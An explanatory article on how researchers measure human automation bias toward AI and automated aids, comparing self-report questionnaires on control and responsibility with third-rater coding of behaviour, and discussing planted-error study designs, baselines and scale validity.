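# Measuring automation bias with questionnaires and with third-rater coding of behaviour

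## What automation bias is and what each measure records

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output, or its silence, instead of checking other available evidence, so that the aid's errors become the person's errors. The aid can be a cockpit warning system, a program that proposes a diagnosis, or a chatbot. Early research studied pilots, and later research has found the same tendency in people using newer tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decision-making, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

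Researchers measure automation bias in two main ways. In self-report, participants answer questions about their attitudes, feelings or conduct, usually on rating scales, and often about how much control and responsibility they felt. In third-rater coding, an outside observer codes what participants did, mainly how far they followed the automated aid and how many of its mistakes they accepted. The two methods often give different results for the same people.

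### The term and its two kinds of error

The term "automation bias" comes from work by Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) used the term in its subtitle. Two years later, *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) defined it as the errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, in this case relying on the aid's output instead of checking the instruments. This definition equates the bias with the errors themselves, whereas later authors mostly mean the tendency behind them. The difference matters for measurement because a researcher can count errors but has to infer a tendency.

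A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation from the aid. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early simulator study by Mosier's group in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

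An omission error is failing to act because the aid did not flag a problem. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading clearly differs from the altitude in the flight plan.

People also miss things when no machine is helping them, so an error count alone does not show that the aid caused the errors. In an experiment described in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students flew a simplified flight simulation, half of them with an automated monitor that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told the aided students that the monitor could be wrong and that every other instrument was always accurate. The monitor stayed silent on six of 100 events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18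 for students without it. The monitor also gave six wrong instructions. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The evidence on omission errors is stronger than the evidence on commission errors, because the unaided group faced exactly the same events. Commission errors had no such comparison, since students without a monitor could not follow one. Some commission errors might reflect a general preference for acting over not acting, an explanation Skitka tested in later studies. Students with the monitor still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

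### Complacency, trust and justified reliance

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its known reliability warrants. The standard account, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), reviews the experiments on complacency and automation bias together and explains both largely through attention. It concludes that complacency arises when an operator has several things to do at once. The manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, so the operator looks at the automated one less and takes longer to notice a failure there. Both experts and novices show the effect, and simple practice does not remove it.

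Reduced attention readily explains omission errors, since a person who has stopped looking at a gauge will miss whatever the aid misses. It explains commission errors less well. Jovchevski and colleagues separate "weak" automation bias, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from "strong" automation bias, in which the person has attended to the evidence and follows the aid anyway. They concede that the weak form overlaps with complacency. The strong form cannot be explained only by where the person looked. They also cite medical studies, such as those of computerised electrocardiogram reading, in which people showed automation bias with no second task competing for their attention.

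Researchers have not settled whether automation bias and complacency are two phenomena or one. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes the literature as divided and uses the two terms interchangeably for simplicity. For measurement, it seems better to keep them separate. Complacency concerns how often a person checks the aid, which a researcher can count even while the aid is right, whereas automation bias shows only when the aid is wrong. Someone who rarely checks may therefore let no errors through if the aid is reliable.

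Trust is an attitude of expecting the aid to help when the outcome is uncertain. Romeo and Conti take this definition from the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, who also require that the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour in which the aid's output, or lack of output, determines what the person does. Compliance is the part of reliance in which the person does what the aid explicitly recommends. Trust usually encourages reliance, but people sometimes rely on things they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom thought risk-assessment software was not especially reliable but still preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of the decision. A trust questionnaire would poorly predict what these respondents do.

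Most reliance on an automated aid is sensible. Over-reliance is relying on the aid when it is wrong and the person could have found out. If no contrary evidence was within reach, or if the workload left no reasonable chance of finding it, the person made an error but did not show automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible when someone with the expertise the role requires could have recognised the contradiction by making their best effort. They exclude evidence that exists in principle but is too hard to reach in practice.

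An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss at length, shows that good and bad reliance look alike to an observer. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 aided estimates, they replaced their own assessment with the system's. The change made the estimate more accurate in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other 38.

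One could object that even those 38 cases were rational. An expert who is unsure of her own estimate and knows that the system has a good record may be right to defer to it, and she isn't biased just because the system was wrong that time. People do seem to reason roughly this way. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another study of AI assistance in pathology, cites older work in which people leaned on automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, whatever the person's self-confidence. Their example is a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, then accepts a high-risk label from a scoring system that he knows was built on data with too few people like the applicant. His low confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to doubt the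 system in this case.

The reply works for the loan officer but less well for the pathologists, because nobody recorded what they knew about the system's weak spots. Judging by outcomes alone would count ordinary bad luck as bias, so the judgment has to depend mainly on whether contrary evidence was within reach.

### What an observer can see

Observers have to infer automation bias from behaviour such as a click, a glance at a gauge, or a long pause. Agreement with the aid is also hard to interpret. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people made judgments using an aid that was right 87% of the time, and they agreed with it on 87% of trials. That rate could reflect blind copying or careful people mostly reaching the right answer unaided. Agreement on the trials where the aid was wrong is more informative. It was 71%, so participants evidently caught some of the errors, but the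 71% may include people who studied the evidence and made the same mistake on their own.

For this reason, researchers usually put mistakes into the aid's output on purpose, so that the observer has cases in which following the aid means giving a wrong answer. The observer then needs a rule for what counts as following. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* had participants judge the probability that a person was guilty, with an AI assessment that was wrong on one trial. It counted participants as compliant if they pressed the button to confirm the assessment, or if they pressed the button to modify it and then chose the same probability as the AI. By that rule, 25 of 150 people complied. The second criterion is sensible, since someone who opens the form and changes nothing has in effect accepted the assessment, but it also counts anyone who properly reconsidered the case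 and reached the same probability.

A person has to code behaviour that is more complex than a button press. A third rater is someone other than the participant and the experimenter running the session who codes the participant's behaviour by written rules. These rules, with their categories and examples, make up the codebook. Many research teams instead use "third rater" for the person who settles disputes between two coders, who is better called the adjudicator. A study may have two third raters with or without an adjudicator. Romeo and Conti, for example, needed no adjudicator when they screened papers for their review, because they resolved their few disagreements by discussion.

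A third rater can record that a participant opened the source document, spent four seconds on it and accepted the aid's answer. The rater cannot see whether she read the document, doubted the answer or had already made up her mind. Questionnaires give access to such beliefs and feelings, but they depend on what the participant remembers, understands and is willing to say, so she cannot report accepting an error she never noticed.

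### Why researchers ask about control and responsibility

Perceived control is how far a person feels able to determine the outcome while using the aid. Perceived responsibility is how far they feel the outcome is theirs to answer for. Questionnaires ask about both because someone who has handed a decision over to a machine may feel less of each. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, describes the mechanism as diffusion of responsibility: people feel less responsible for a task when they share it with co-workers, and the same can happen when they share it with an automated system. The study separates responsibility from accountability, which is the obligation to explain and justify a decision to others.

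Some evidence supports the inference. In Skitka's flight simulation, the aided students who agreed more strongly that the monitor let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Mosier and colleagues reported that pilots who felt accountable double-checked the automation more. The students answered after the session, though, so their ratings may describe what they had just done rather than what caused it.

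The inference is weaker for perceived control. A person who copies the aid's answer may still have pressed the button herself and been free to press another, so she is not mistaken if she says she was in control. Ratings of control fit this account. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, people performed a continuous action with different amounts of computer assistance. They felt more in control with 33% automation than with none. Their ratings at 66% did not differ significantly from those with no automation, and fell below that level only under full automation.

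In three experiments reported in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) found that participants had a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, when the level of automation was higher, but a stronger one when the automation was more reliable. People are also tempted to stop checking a reliable aid, so they could feel more in control in the same conditions that make over-reliance more likely.

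This may have happened in a driving study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026). Drivers who reacted more slowly when the automation failed without warning reported more control, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Complacency would explain this, but of the two control modes, the one with the higher control ratings also had the faster reactions, which is evidence against that explanation.

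Ratings can also reflect what people have been told about their role. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read one of three descriptions of a legal decision. As the AI's role in the description grew, mean perceived control fell from 5.07 to 3.32 on a seven-point scale, and the responsibility assigned to the human fell from 5.56 to 3.87. The paper cautions that its control ratings are close to what the scenarios stated about human authority. Participants also had no chance to over-rely on an AI, so the drop cannot show that people who feel less control check its output less.

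### Reliability and convergent validity

The reliability of a measure is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not measurement noise. (The literature also uses "reliability" for how often the aid is right, which is a separate matter.) A measure has low reliability if measuring the same people again would rank them quite differently. For questionnaires, researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how closely the answers to related questions go together. Values near 1 mean there is little noise from inconsistency among those answers.

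A measure can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, so researchers also check convergent validity, the degree to which two measures of supposedly the same thing agree. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* measured trust with a single question. After a reviewer doubted that this was good enough, the researchers repeated part of the work with an established trust questionnaire alongside it. Both measures showed the same differences between groups, and their scores correlated highly. This supports using the single question, but it leaves open whether either score has much to do with behaviour, since two self-reports could miss the same things.

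The evidence on whether questionnaires agree with behavioural measures is mixed. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, trust ratings correlated with compliance at 0.59 in one group and 0.67 in the other (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). However, participants who complied more also manoeuvred more safely, so the ratings mostly tracked useful compliance. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a ten-question trust scale had good internal consistency (alpha 0.84) but correlated with none of the other variables, including a score for how much people followed the face-recognition system. The researchers computed that score from the improvement in each person's accuracy, so anyone who trusted the system and followed its mistakes would have lost points. This may be part of why no correlation appeared.

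Suppose a participant reports full control and full responsibility, but the third rater records that she let five of six planted errors through. The disagreement could mean that one of the measures is noisy or badly built. It could also mean that both are sound, and that she sincerely feels in charge of decisions that the aid in effect made.

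## Designing a task in which over-reliance can be observed

Following correct advice looks the same whether or not the person checked it, so a study of over-reliance needs errors planted in the aid's output. The researchers must know the right answer to each case, and participants need access to enough evidence to detect the errors. A comparison group must also work on the same cases without the aid, as in Skitka's flight simulation.

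In an invented study that serves as a running example, 60 people each decide 20 insurance claims with the help of an AI aid. The aid recommends paying or rejecting each claim and is wrong on five of them. In each of those five, the claim file contains something that contradicts the aid, such as a policy that lapsed a week before the accident. An unaided group decides the same claims and gets one of those five wrong on average. If the aided participants also get about one of the five wrong, the researchers have found some difficult claims but no automation bias. The researchers record all sessions, and every participant fills in a questionnaire afterwards.

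Comparing performance with and without the AI can greatly change how errors are interpreted. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. The AI therefore can't be blamed for all of the 61% missed with it, because the readers would have missed more than a quarter of these cancers anyway.

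Testing whether flawed advice is worse than no advice requires a baseline without advice. In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unmodified recommendations. The average includes three cases with sound advice, so the drop on the other three was probably larger. But we cannot tell from this trial whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice, because good advice may have raised the other group's score. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals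 that did have a baseline, and incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it.

### How many errors to plant, and where

If each person gets only one planted error, a moment's inattention can decide their whole score. More errors give a steadier measure, but people also learn from them that the aid is unreliable. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

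Based on the record participants had seen, a chance at the reward was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively, so their bids varied much less than the tool's success rate did. Participants may have doubted their chances because they had to write their own prompts. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones, but found no significant difference in the bids. At least in this task, how often the tool failed mattered more than whether the diagrams it failed on were simple or complex.

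Many real systems fail much less often than experimental ones. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators whose systems fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the task manually. An aid that is wrong on a quarter of claims probably makes people more watchful than a good commercial product would.

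One remedy is to let the aid build a good record first. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

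Sánchez objects that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, so the experiment gives no estimate of the effect in routine screening. This is a good objection to using the figures to predict how many misreadings a screening programme would have. The share of wrong suggestions that readers follow is a separate quantity and might be higher with a system that hardly ever fails, since readers would have less reason to check its suggestions.

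The first error in a session also differs from later ones because, until then, the participant has only seen the aid succeed. If she catches the error, she has a reason to check the remaining cases, and her later scores partly reflect what she has learned. If she misses it and nobody tells her, she still has no reason to doubt the aid when the second error arrives. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes this dilemma in driving research, where a reliable estimate of how drivers respond requires several repetitions of the same failure, but drivers may become highly practised at responding to it.

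It is unclear how much order matters in practice. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* cites a study in which the order of correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones. However, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that automated aid made people more efficient on difficult tasks when each type of aid came in its own block, and that the gain was less apparent when reliable, unreliable and unaided trials were mixed. It seems safest to vary the order between participants and to analyse each person's first error separately. In the claims study, the aid is right on the first few claims, and its five errors then come at different points for different participants.

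### How costly checking should be

Checking the aid's recommendation has to take some effort, or nobody would be tempted to skip it. If the lapsed policy date stood in large type beside the recommendation, almost everyone would notice it. But if finding the date took an hour, following the aid without checking would hardly be over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

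Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI helps clinicians more with some tasks than with others. A radiologist can check a flagged spot on an image by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as an untested hypothesis, but it still gives a designer a good reason to make checking take as much effort as it does in the job under study, because an easier check would make people look more careful than they are at work. The task should also make checking observable. In the claims study, the policy and the accident report are on separate tabs, so the recording shows whether a participant opened them.

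### Whether people answer before they see the advice

A one-step task shows participants the advice from the start, while a two-step task has them answer alone, see the advice and then choose whether to revise their answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the two-step form and adds a stage in which users learn whether they and the AI were right, then rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The two-step form lets researchers see when someone gives up a right answer after seeing the advice, which is much stronger evidence of over-reliance than a wrong answer alone.

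However, answering first can change how people treat the advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) warns that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after spending time and effort on their own decision. A two-step experiment could therefore underestimate over-reliance on a product that shows its advice immediately. The claims study uses one-step decisions, as most office software does, and takes its baseline from the unaided group.

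A third option is to have people do the whole set alone and later repeat it with the aid. The interval between the two rounds matters because people who remember a case may stick to their earlier answer, or may have thought about it further in the meantime. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases without and then with a language model on a single day, and the paper lists the lack of an interval among its limitations.

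### The pathology experiment

*Stuck on Suggestions* reports the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in full. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years of experience. Each participant judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

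The researchers used the real errors of a working detection system instead of inventing them. They trained the system on one collection of breast cancer images, then applied it to images from that collection and two others. It was highly accurate on about half of the study images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because many came from sources unlike its training data. The participants therefore saw realistic mistakes, but the researchers had less control over their number and severity.

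The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that percentage. They counted a case as automation bias only if the expert had been correct alone, the system was wrong, and the expert was wrong when working with the system. This excludes images that the expert misjudged from the start. The cases that met this rule are the 38 harmful changes of mind mentioned earlier, about 7% of the 560 aided estimates. This is close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review had found in other medical fields.

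The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including many in which such a reversal was impossible because the system was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate must have been higher among the estimates where a reversal was possible.

The countdown did not make these reversals more frequent, with 19 among the 280 estimates in each condition, but it did seem to make them worse. In the reversed cases, the final estimate was off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. The researchers did not test this difference for significance because there were so few cases.

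They also measured how far the experts' estimates moved towards the system's, whether or not anyone crossed the threshold. A regression predicted each aided estimate from the expert's earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the system's estimate (weight 0.44). For the same earlier estimate, a system estimate 10 points higher went with a final answer about 4.4 points higher. The system's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. When the system was further from the truth than the expert had been, its weight was still 0.30. More experienced experts relied on the system less, while those who felt more confident during the aided round relied on it more.

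Overall, the system reduced the average error from 13.6 points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under the countdown.

The main weakness for measuring automation bias is that nobody judged the images a second time without the AI. Visual estimates vary a good deal, and an expert who said 22% one week might say 28% two weeks later even without the AI. Some of the 38 reversals could therefore be ordinary inconsistency, and some of the movement towards the AI's estimates could come from taking a second look at the same image. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how large these effects were.

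### Who takes part and what they have at stake

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examines why some studies find automation bias and others don't. It covers studies of AI systems that support data analysis, most of which explain their recommendations. Only 12 of the 41 papers reported tests with the domain experts the system was meant for. The others recruited data analysts or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

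The survey counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five that found it gave crowdworkers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave people with relevant expertise a task that was not part of their work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three had experts do a realistic version of their own work, and these found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts tasks that suited their expertise. These counts are somewhat unreliable, since the three groups add up to ten studies rather than nine and the list of nine includes one study twice.

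Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the automation bias in earlier studies could come from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. This is plausible, because a crowdworker who earns more by finishing sooner has a good reason to accept whatever the AI proposes. But most of the studies that found bias also asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to check than judgments about the present. And the radiologists in the mammography experiment were experts doing a familiar kind of task, yet wrong suggestions misled them badly. No real patients were at stake, so expertise and a realistic task may not be enough to prevent over-reliance when a wrong answer has no consequences.

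Money can replace some of the missing stake. Participants in the diagram experiment paid for the tool out of a fixed sum and earned the reward only if it succeeded, so a careless bid could lose them money. Anthis and colleagues also used an attention check and blocked pasting into the interface to discourage automated answers. These measures make crowdworkers more useful for studying how people in general respond to errors, but they don't give crowdworkers an expert's ability to spot errors. If the 60 people in the claims study were crowdworkers on a flat fee, we could learn little about a claims office from the results.

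### Feedback, deception and debriefing

Feedback after each case lets a researcher follow how trust and reliance change, as in *Adjust for Trust*. Two participants may also reach the tenth case with quite different experiences, depending on which errors they accepted. Anthis and colleagues prevented this kind of learning by withholding the results of participants' own prompts until the end. Feedback is more useful when the question is how many errors people will tolerate before they abandon the aid, because without feedback they may never learn of most of the errors. The claims study gives no feedback, on the assumption that a claims handler rarely hears about a wrong decision on the same day.

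Planted errors usually involve some deception. The radiologists in the mammography experiment believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The pathology experiment avoided this by using a working system's own mistakes. Researchers can also tell participants beforehand that the aid can be wrong, without saying where. This is more honest and matches what a responsible employer would say, though it may make participants more careful.

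Participants should learn afterwards which advice was false, especially professionals who might take a wrong diagnosis or rule back to their work. The debriefing has to wait until they have filled in the questionnaire, because someone who has just heard that she accepted four wrong recommendations will probably give a different account of how much control she had.

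## Asking people about control and responsibility

Whether a participant in the claims study was "in control" depends on what "control" means. She could reject any of the aid's recommendations, but each one was already there when she began the claim, and she may have accepted most of them within seconds. If researchers ask only how much control she had, she might think of the reject button and answer 7 out of 7, or think of her quick clicks and answer 3. They therefore first choose which kind of control or responsibility to measure. Then they write several questions about it, decide when to ask them and how to combine the answers, and test the questions on people outside the main study.

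### Kinds of control and responsibility

The ability to intervene means being able to change what happens when the aid goes wrong. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, propose a similar idea for drivers, perceived behavioural control over automation. A driver has it if she expects both that the system will drive the car and that she can take over when she needs or wants to. A questionnaire should probably ask about these expectations separately, since a driver can be sure of one and doubt the other.

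A person has authority to decide if her decision is the one that counts under the rules. A junior claims handler with a working reject button can intervene, but she lacks authority if she must ask a supervisor before using it. Felt authorship is the sense that an action was one's own. A senior handler with full authority may lack this sense if she clicks through the recommendations so fast that none of the decisions feels like hers.

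Responsibility divides in a similar way. Causal responsibility is about whether the person's actions made a difference to the result, role-based responsibility about what her position obliged her to do, and moral responsibility about whether she deserves blame or credit. The claims study could use items like these, each with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Facet | Sample item |
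|---|---|
| Ability to intervene | I could have overruled the aid on any claim if I had wanted to. |
| Authority to decide | The rules of the task left the final decision on each claim to me. |
| Felt authorship | When I submitted a decision, it felt like my own. |
| Causal responsibility | Some claims would have ended differently without me. |
| Role-based responsibility | It was my job to notice when a recommendation did not fit the file. |
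| Moral responsibility | If I rejected a valid claim, I deserve some of the blame. |

A participant who accepted four of the five wrong recommendations without opening the policy tab could truthfully agree with the items on intervention, authority and role, but might disagree with the one on authorship. Averaging all six answers would give a middling score and hide this difference. The role item is especially easy to misread, because someone can agree that checking was her job and still not have done it. The causal item is the easiest to check, because researchers can also compute causal responsibility from behaviour.

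### Writing, timing, scoring and testing the items

Each item should ask about one thing. Someone who felt responsible but not in control has no good answer to "I felt in control of and responsible for my decisions". Using several items per facet also makes the score more stable, because an unusual reading of one item affects it less.

Researchers find questionnaire items in different ways. *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem solving*, a summary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describes how Hou and colleagues combined the stages of solving a problem with the sources a student could rely on (the AI, herself or her peers), which makes it harder to forget a stage. *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale*, which presents a questionnaire on dependence on generative AI, used semi-structured interviews, which can show what words people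 themselves use. A researcher studying claims handlers could do both, writing items for each step of a decision and then asking a few handlers what they take "my own decision" to mean.

When to ask depends on the facet. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, recommend measuring a person's general inclination to trust before she uses the system, and her trust in that system during or after use. By the same reasoning, researchers can ask about authority before the first claim, which also checks that participants understood the instructions. They can ask whether participants feel like the authors of their decisions only after participants have made some.

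Kohn and colleagues also warn that infrequent ratings may miss how trust changes over time. A single answer after 20 claims has to sum up the whole session, and the last few claims may influence it too much. Asking after every claim would capture changes, but it might remind people to check the aid and so change the behaviour under study. Participants in the claims study answer once, between the last claim and the debriefing.

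The researchers reverse the scores of any negatively worded items, average the answers within each facet, and report six scores. They add facets together only if testing shows that the answers rise and fall together. The usual test is factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers follow this pattern. Researchers use an exploratory analysis to find the groups in the data and a confirmatory analysis to check whether the same groups fit new data.

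Hou and colleagues used 800 responses from students working on a 3D maze for the exploratory step. They confirmed the result with 730 other responses from the maze and 1,173 from a policy-drafting task. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, the items formed four groups, for reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use, with an overall alpha of 0.84. Alpha does not measure whether people would answer the same way a month later. For the dependence scale, researchers checked this by retesting 100 students after four weeks.

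The claims study's 60 participants are too few for this kind of testing. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) followed a rule of thumb of 20 observations for every quantity the analysis has to estimate. By that rule, the claims questionnaire, with three items for each of the six facets, would need well over 360 people, so the researchers would first have to test it in a separate online sample.

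Researchers who use someone else's questionnaire should find out which of these steps its developers took. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), a page in a catalogue of scales for human–robot interaction, applies an expert checklist to a trust questionnaire by Moritz Körber. The questionnaire meets the criteria for reporting reliability and validity but fails two others, because Körber did not list the final items or test the factor structure a second time. He also added two items after finishing the analysis. A good alpha therefore does not guarantee that anyone has confirmed what the items measure together.

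### Ratings of agency in the balloon experiments

In their experiments on automation and risk-taking, Chen and Zhang measured the sense of agency with one question that participants answered many times. The participants, all students, inflated balloons on a screen. Each pump added a little money, but if the balloon burst, they lost what they had earned on it. The main measure of risk-taking was the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. The first of the three experiments included no ratings. Its 55 participants took fewer risks when a computer did the pumping, averaging 14.8 pumps, compared with 17.0 when they pumped the balloon themselves.

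In the second experiment, 43 students inflated 120 balloons each. After every balloon, they answered "To what extent did you feel in control of the inflation?" on a seven-point scale. The computer did the pumping throughout, and the conditions differed only in how the inflation began. At the highest level of automation, it began by itself. At the next level, participants had two seconds to press a key that the computer chose. At the low level, they pressed the computer's key whenever they liked, and with no automation they chose both the key and the moment. Chen and Zhang report that the mean rating rose as automation decreased, from 3.77 at the highest level to 4.10, 4.58 and finally 5.12 with no automation.

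In all four conditions, however, participants could stop the inflation at any moment by pressing the space bar, and the stopping point determined how much they earned. They had the same control over the outcome in every condition, yet their ratings differed by more than a point. The question therefore seems to have measured how much participants felt they had started the inflation more than how much they felt they controlled the result. A question about stopping would have been a better measure of control over the result. Some of the difference may also come from the instructions, which explained the sense of agency with examples, and from the text before each balloon, which announced how the inflation would start.

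The third experiment varied the aid's reliability. A warning flashed when the balloon was about halfway to its bursting point, but only on 80%, 50% or 20% of balloons, and the screen showed the 51 participants beforehand which rate applied. Mean ratings of control were 3.91 at 80% reliability, 3.72 at 50% and 3.46 at 20%. Participants also pumped more when the warnings were more reliable, averaging 37.4 pumps at 80% and 32.5 at 20%. They took more risk when they had better information, and the number of burst balloons did not differ significantly, so the extra pumping is hardly evidence of over-reliance.

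An earlier study by Vantrepotte and colleagues found the opposite: operators felt more in control when the system was less reliable. Chen and Zhang suggest that the type of error explains the difference. Vantrepotte and colleagues varied how often the system gave false alarms, which may force people to think harder for themselves. Chen and Zhang varied how often it failed to warn, and people who can count on a warning can better predict what will happen. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying both kinds of error in the same balloon task. If it is right, participants in the claims study could rate their control differently with an aid that wrongly rejects five claims than with one that wrongly pays five.

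Chen and Zhang also conclude that the sense of agency fully explains the effect of the level of automation on risk-taking and partly explains the effect of reliability. They base this on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. For reliability, 0.55 pumps of the effect passed through the ratings and 2.14 pumps did not, so the ratings accounted for about a fifth of it.

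Even that fifth may be too high. Participants rated each balloon afterwards, and someone who has just banked a well-filled balloon may feel more in control because of it. The analysis also pooled the unburst balloons of all participants, so a person who habitually gives high ratings and pumps for a long time adds dozens of data points that strengthen the link. The experiments give good evidence that the automation changed the ratings, but much weaker evidence that feeling in control changed what people did.

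### Complacency potential, trust and single questions

Researchers often use an existing questionnaire in place of a direct measure of automation bias. Complacency-potential scales are meant to identify people who tend to monitor automation too little, whatever the system. Singh and colleagues published the original scale in 1993. Its 16 statements are mostly about confidence in particular technologies. One compares the safety of depositing money at a cash machine with that of using a human teller. Responses to such statements probably reflect trust more than monitoring.

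The original scale is also dated and was less reliable in a later test. Singh and colleagues reported alphas between 0.82 and 0.95 for its four groups of items, based on 139 people. The team that published a revised scale in 2019 gave the 12 original items they could obtain to 475 online workers, and found an alpha of 0.71 for one group and between 0.34 and 0.39 for the other three. Neither the four groups nor a single total fitted the answers well, although many studies had used the total. Some of the original items referred to video recorders and library card catalogues.

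The 2019 revision has ten items about automation in general, many set in a busy situation. They form two five-item scales, one about using automation to lighten one's workload (alpha 0.84) and one about whether automation needs watching (alpha 0.77). The scales correlated at only 0.14, so adding their scores makes little sense.

Only the monitoring scale did much to predict how often people said they would check an automated system in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy. Higher scorers said they would check less, with a correlation of −0.38. Users could misread the scale's direction, because the published account describes high scorers as less complacent in one place and as less inclined to monitor in another. The wording of the items supports the reading that high scorers are less inclined to monitor. The validation relied on what respondents said they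 would do, and nobody observed them monitoring a system.

Trust scales are more common. The most widely used one, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, has 12 items with answers from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian and colleagues regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, so many researchers reverse the negative items and compute a single score.

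Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale with 1,485 people in the United States, each of whom watched a video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed badly. A single dimension fitted the answers poorly. Separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted better, but one index of misfit fell only from 0.157 to 0.103, when it should have been below 0.06. The alphas were 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust. Scharowski and colleagues recommend computing two scores, with items 6 to 12 for trust and items 1 to 5 for distrust. They also warn that rewording a validated scale can change what it measures, though they replaced "system" with "AI".

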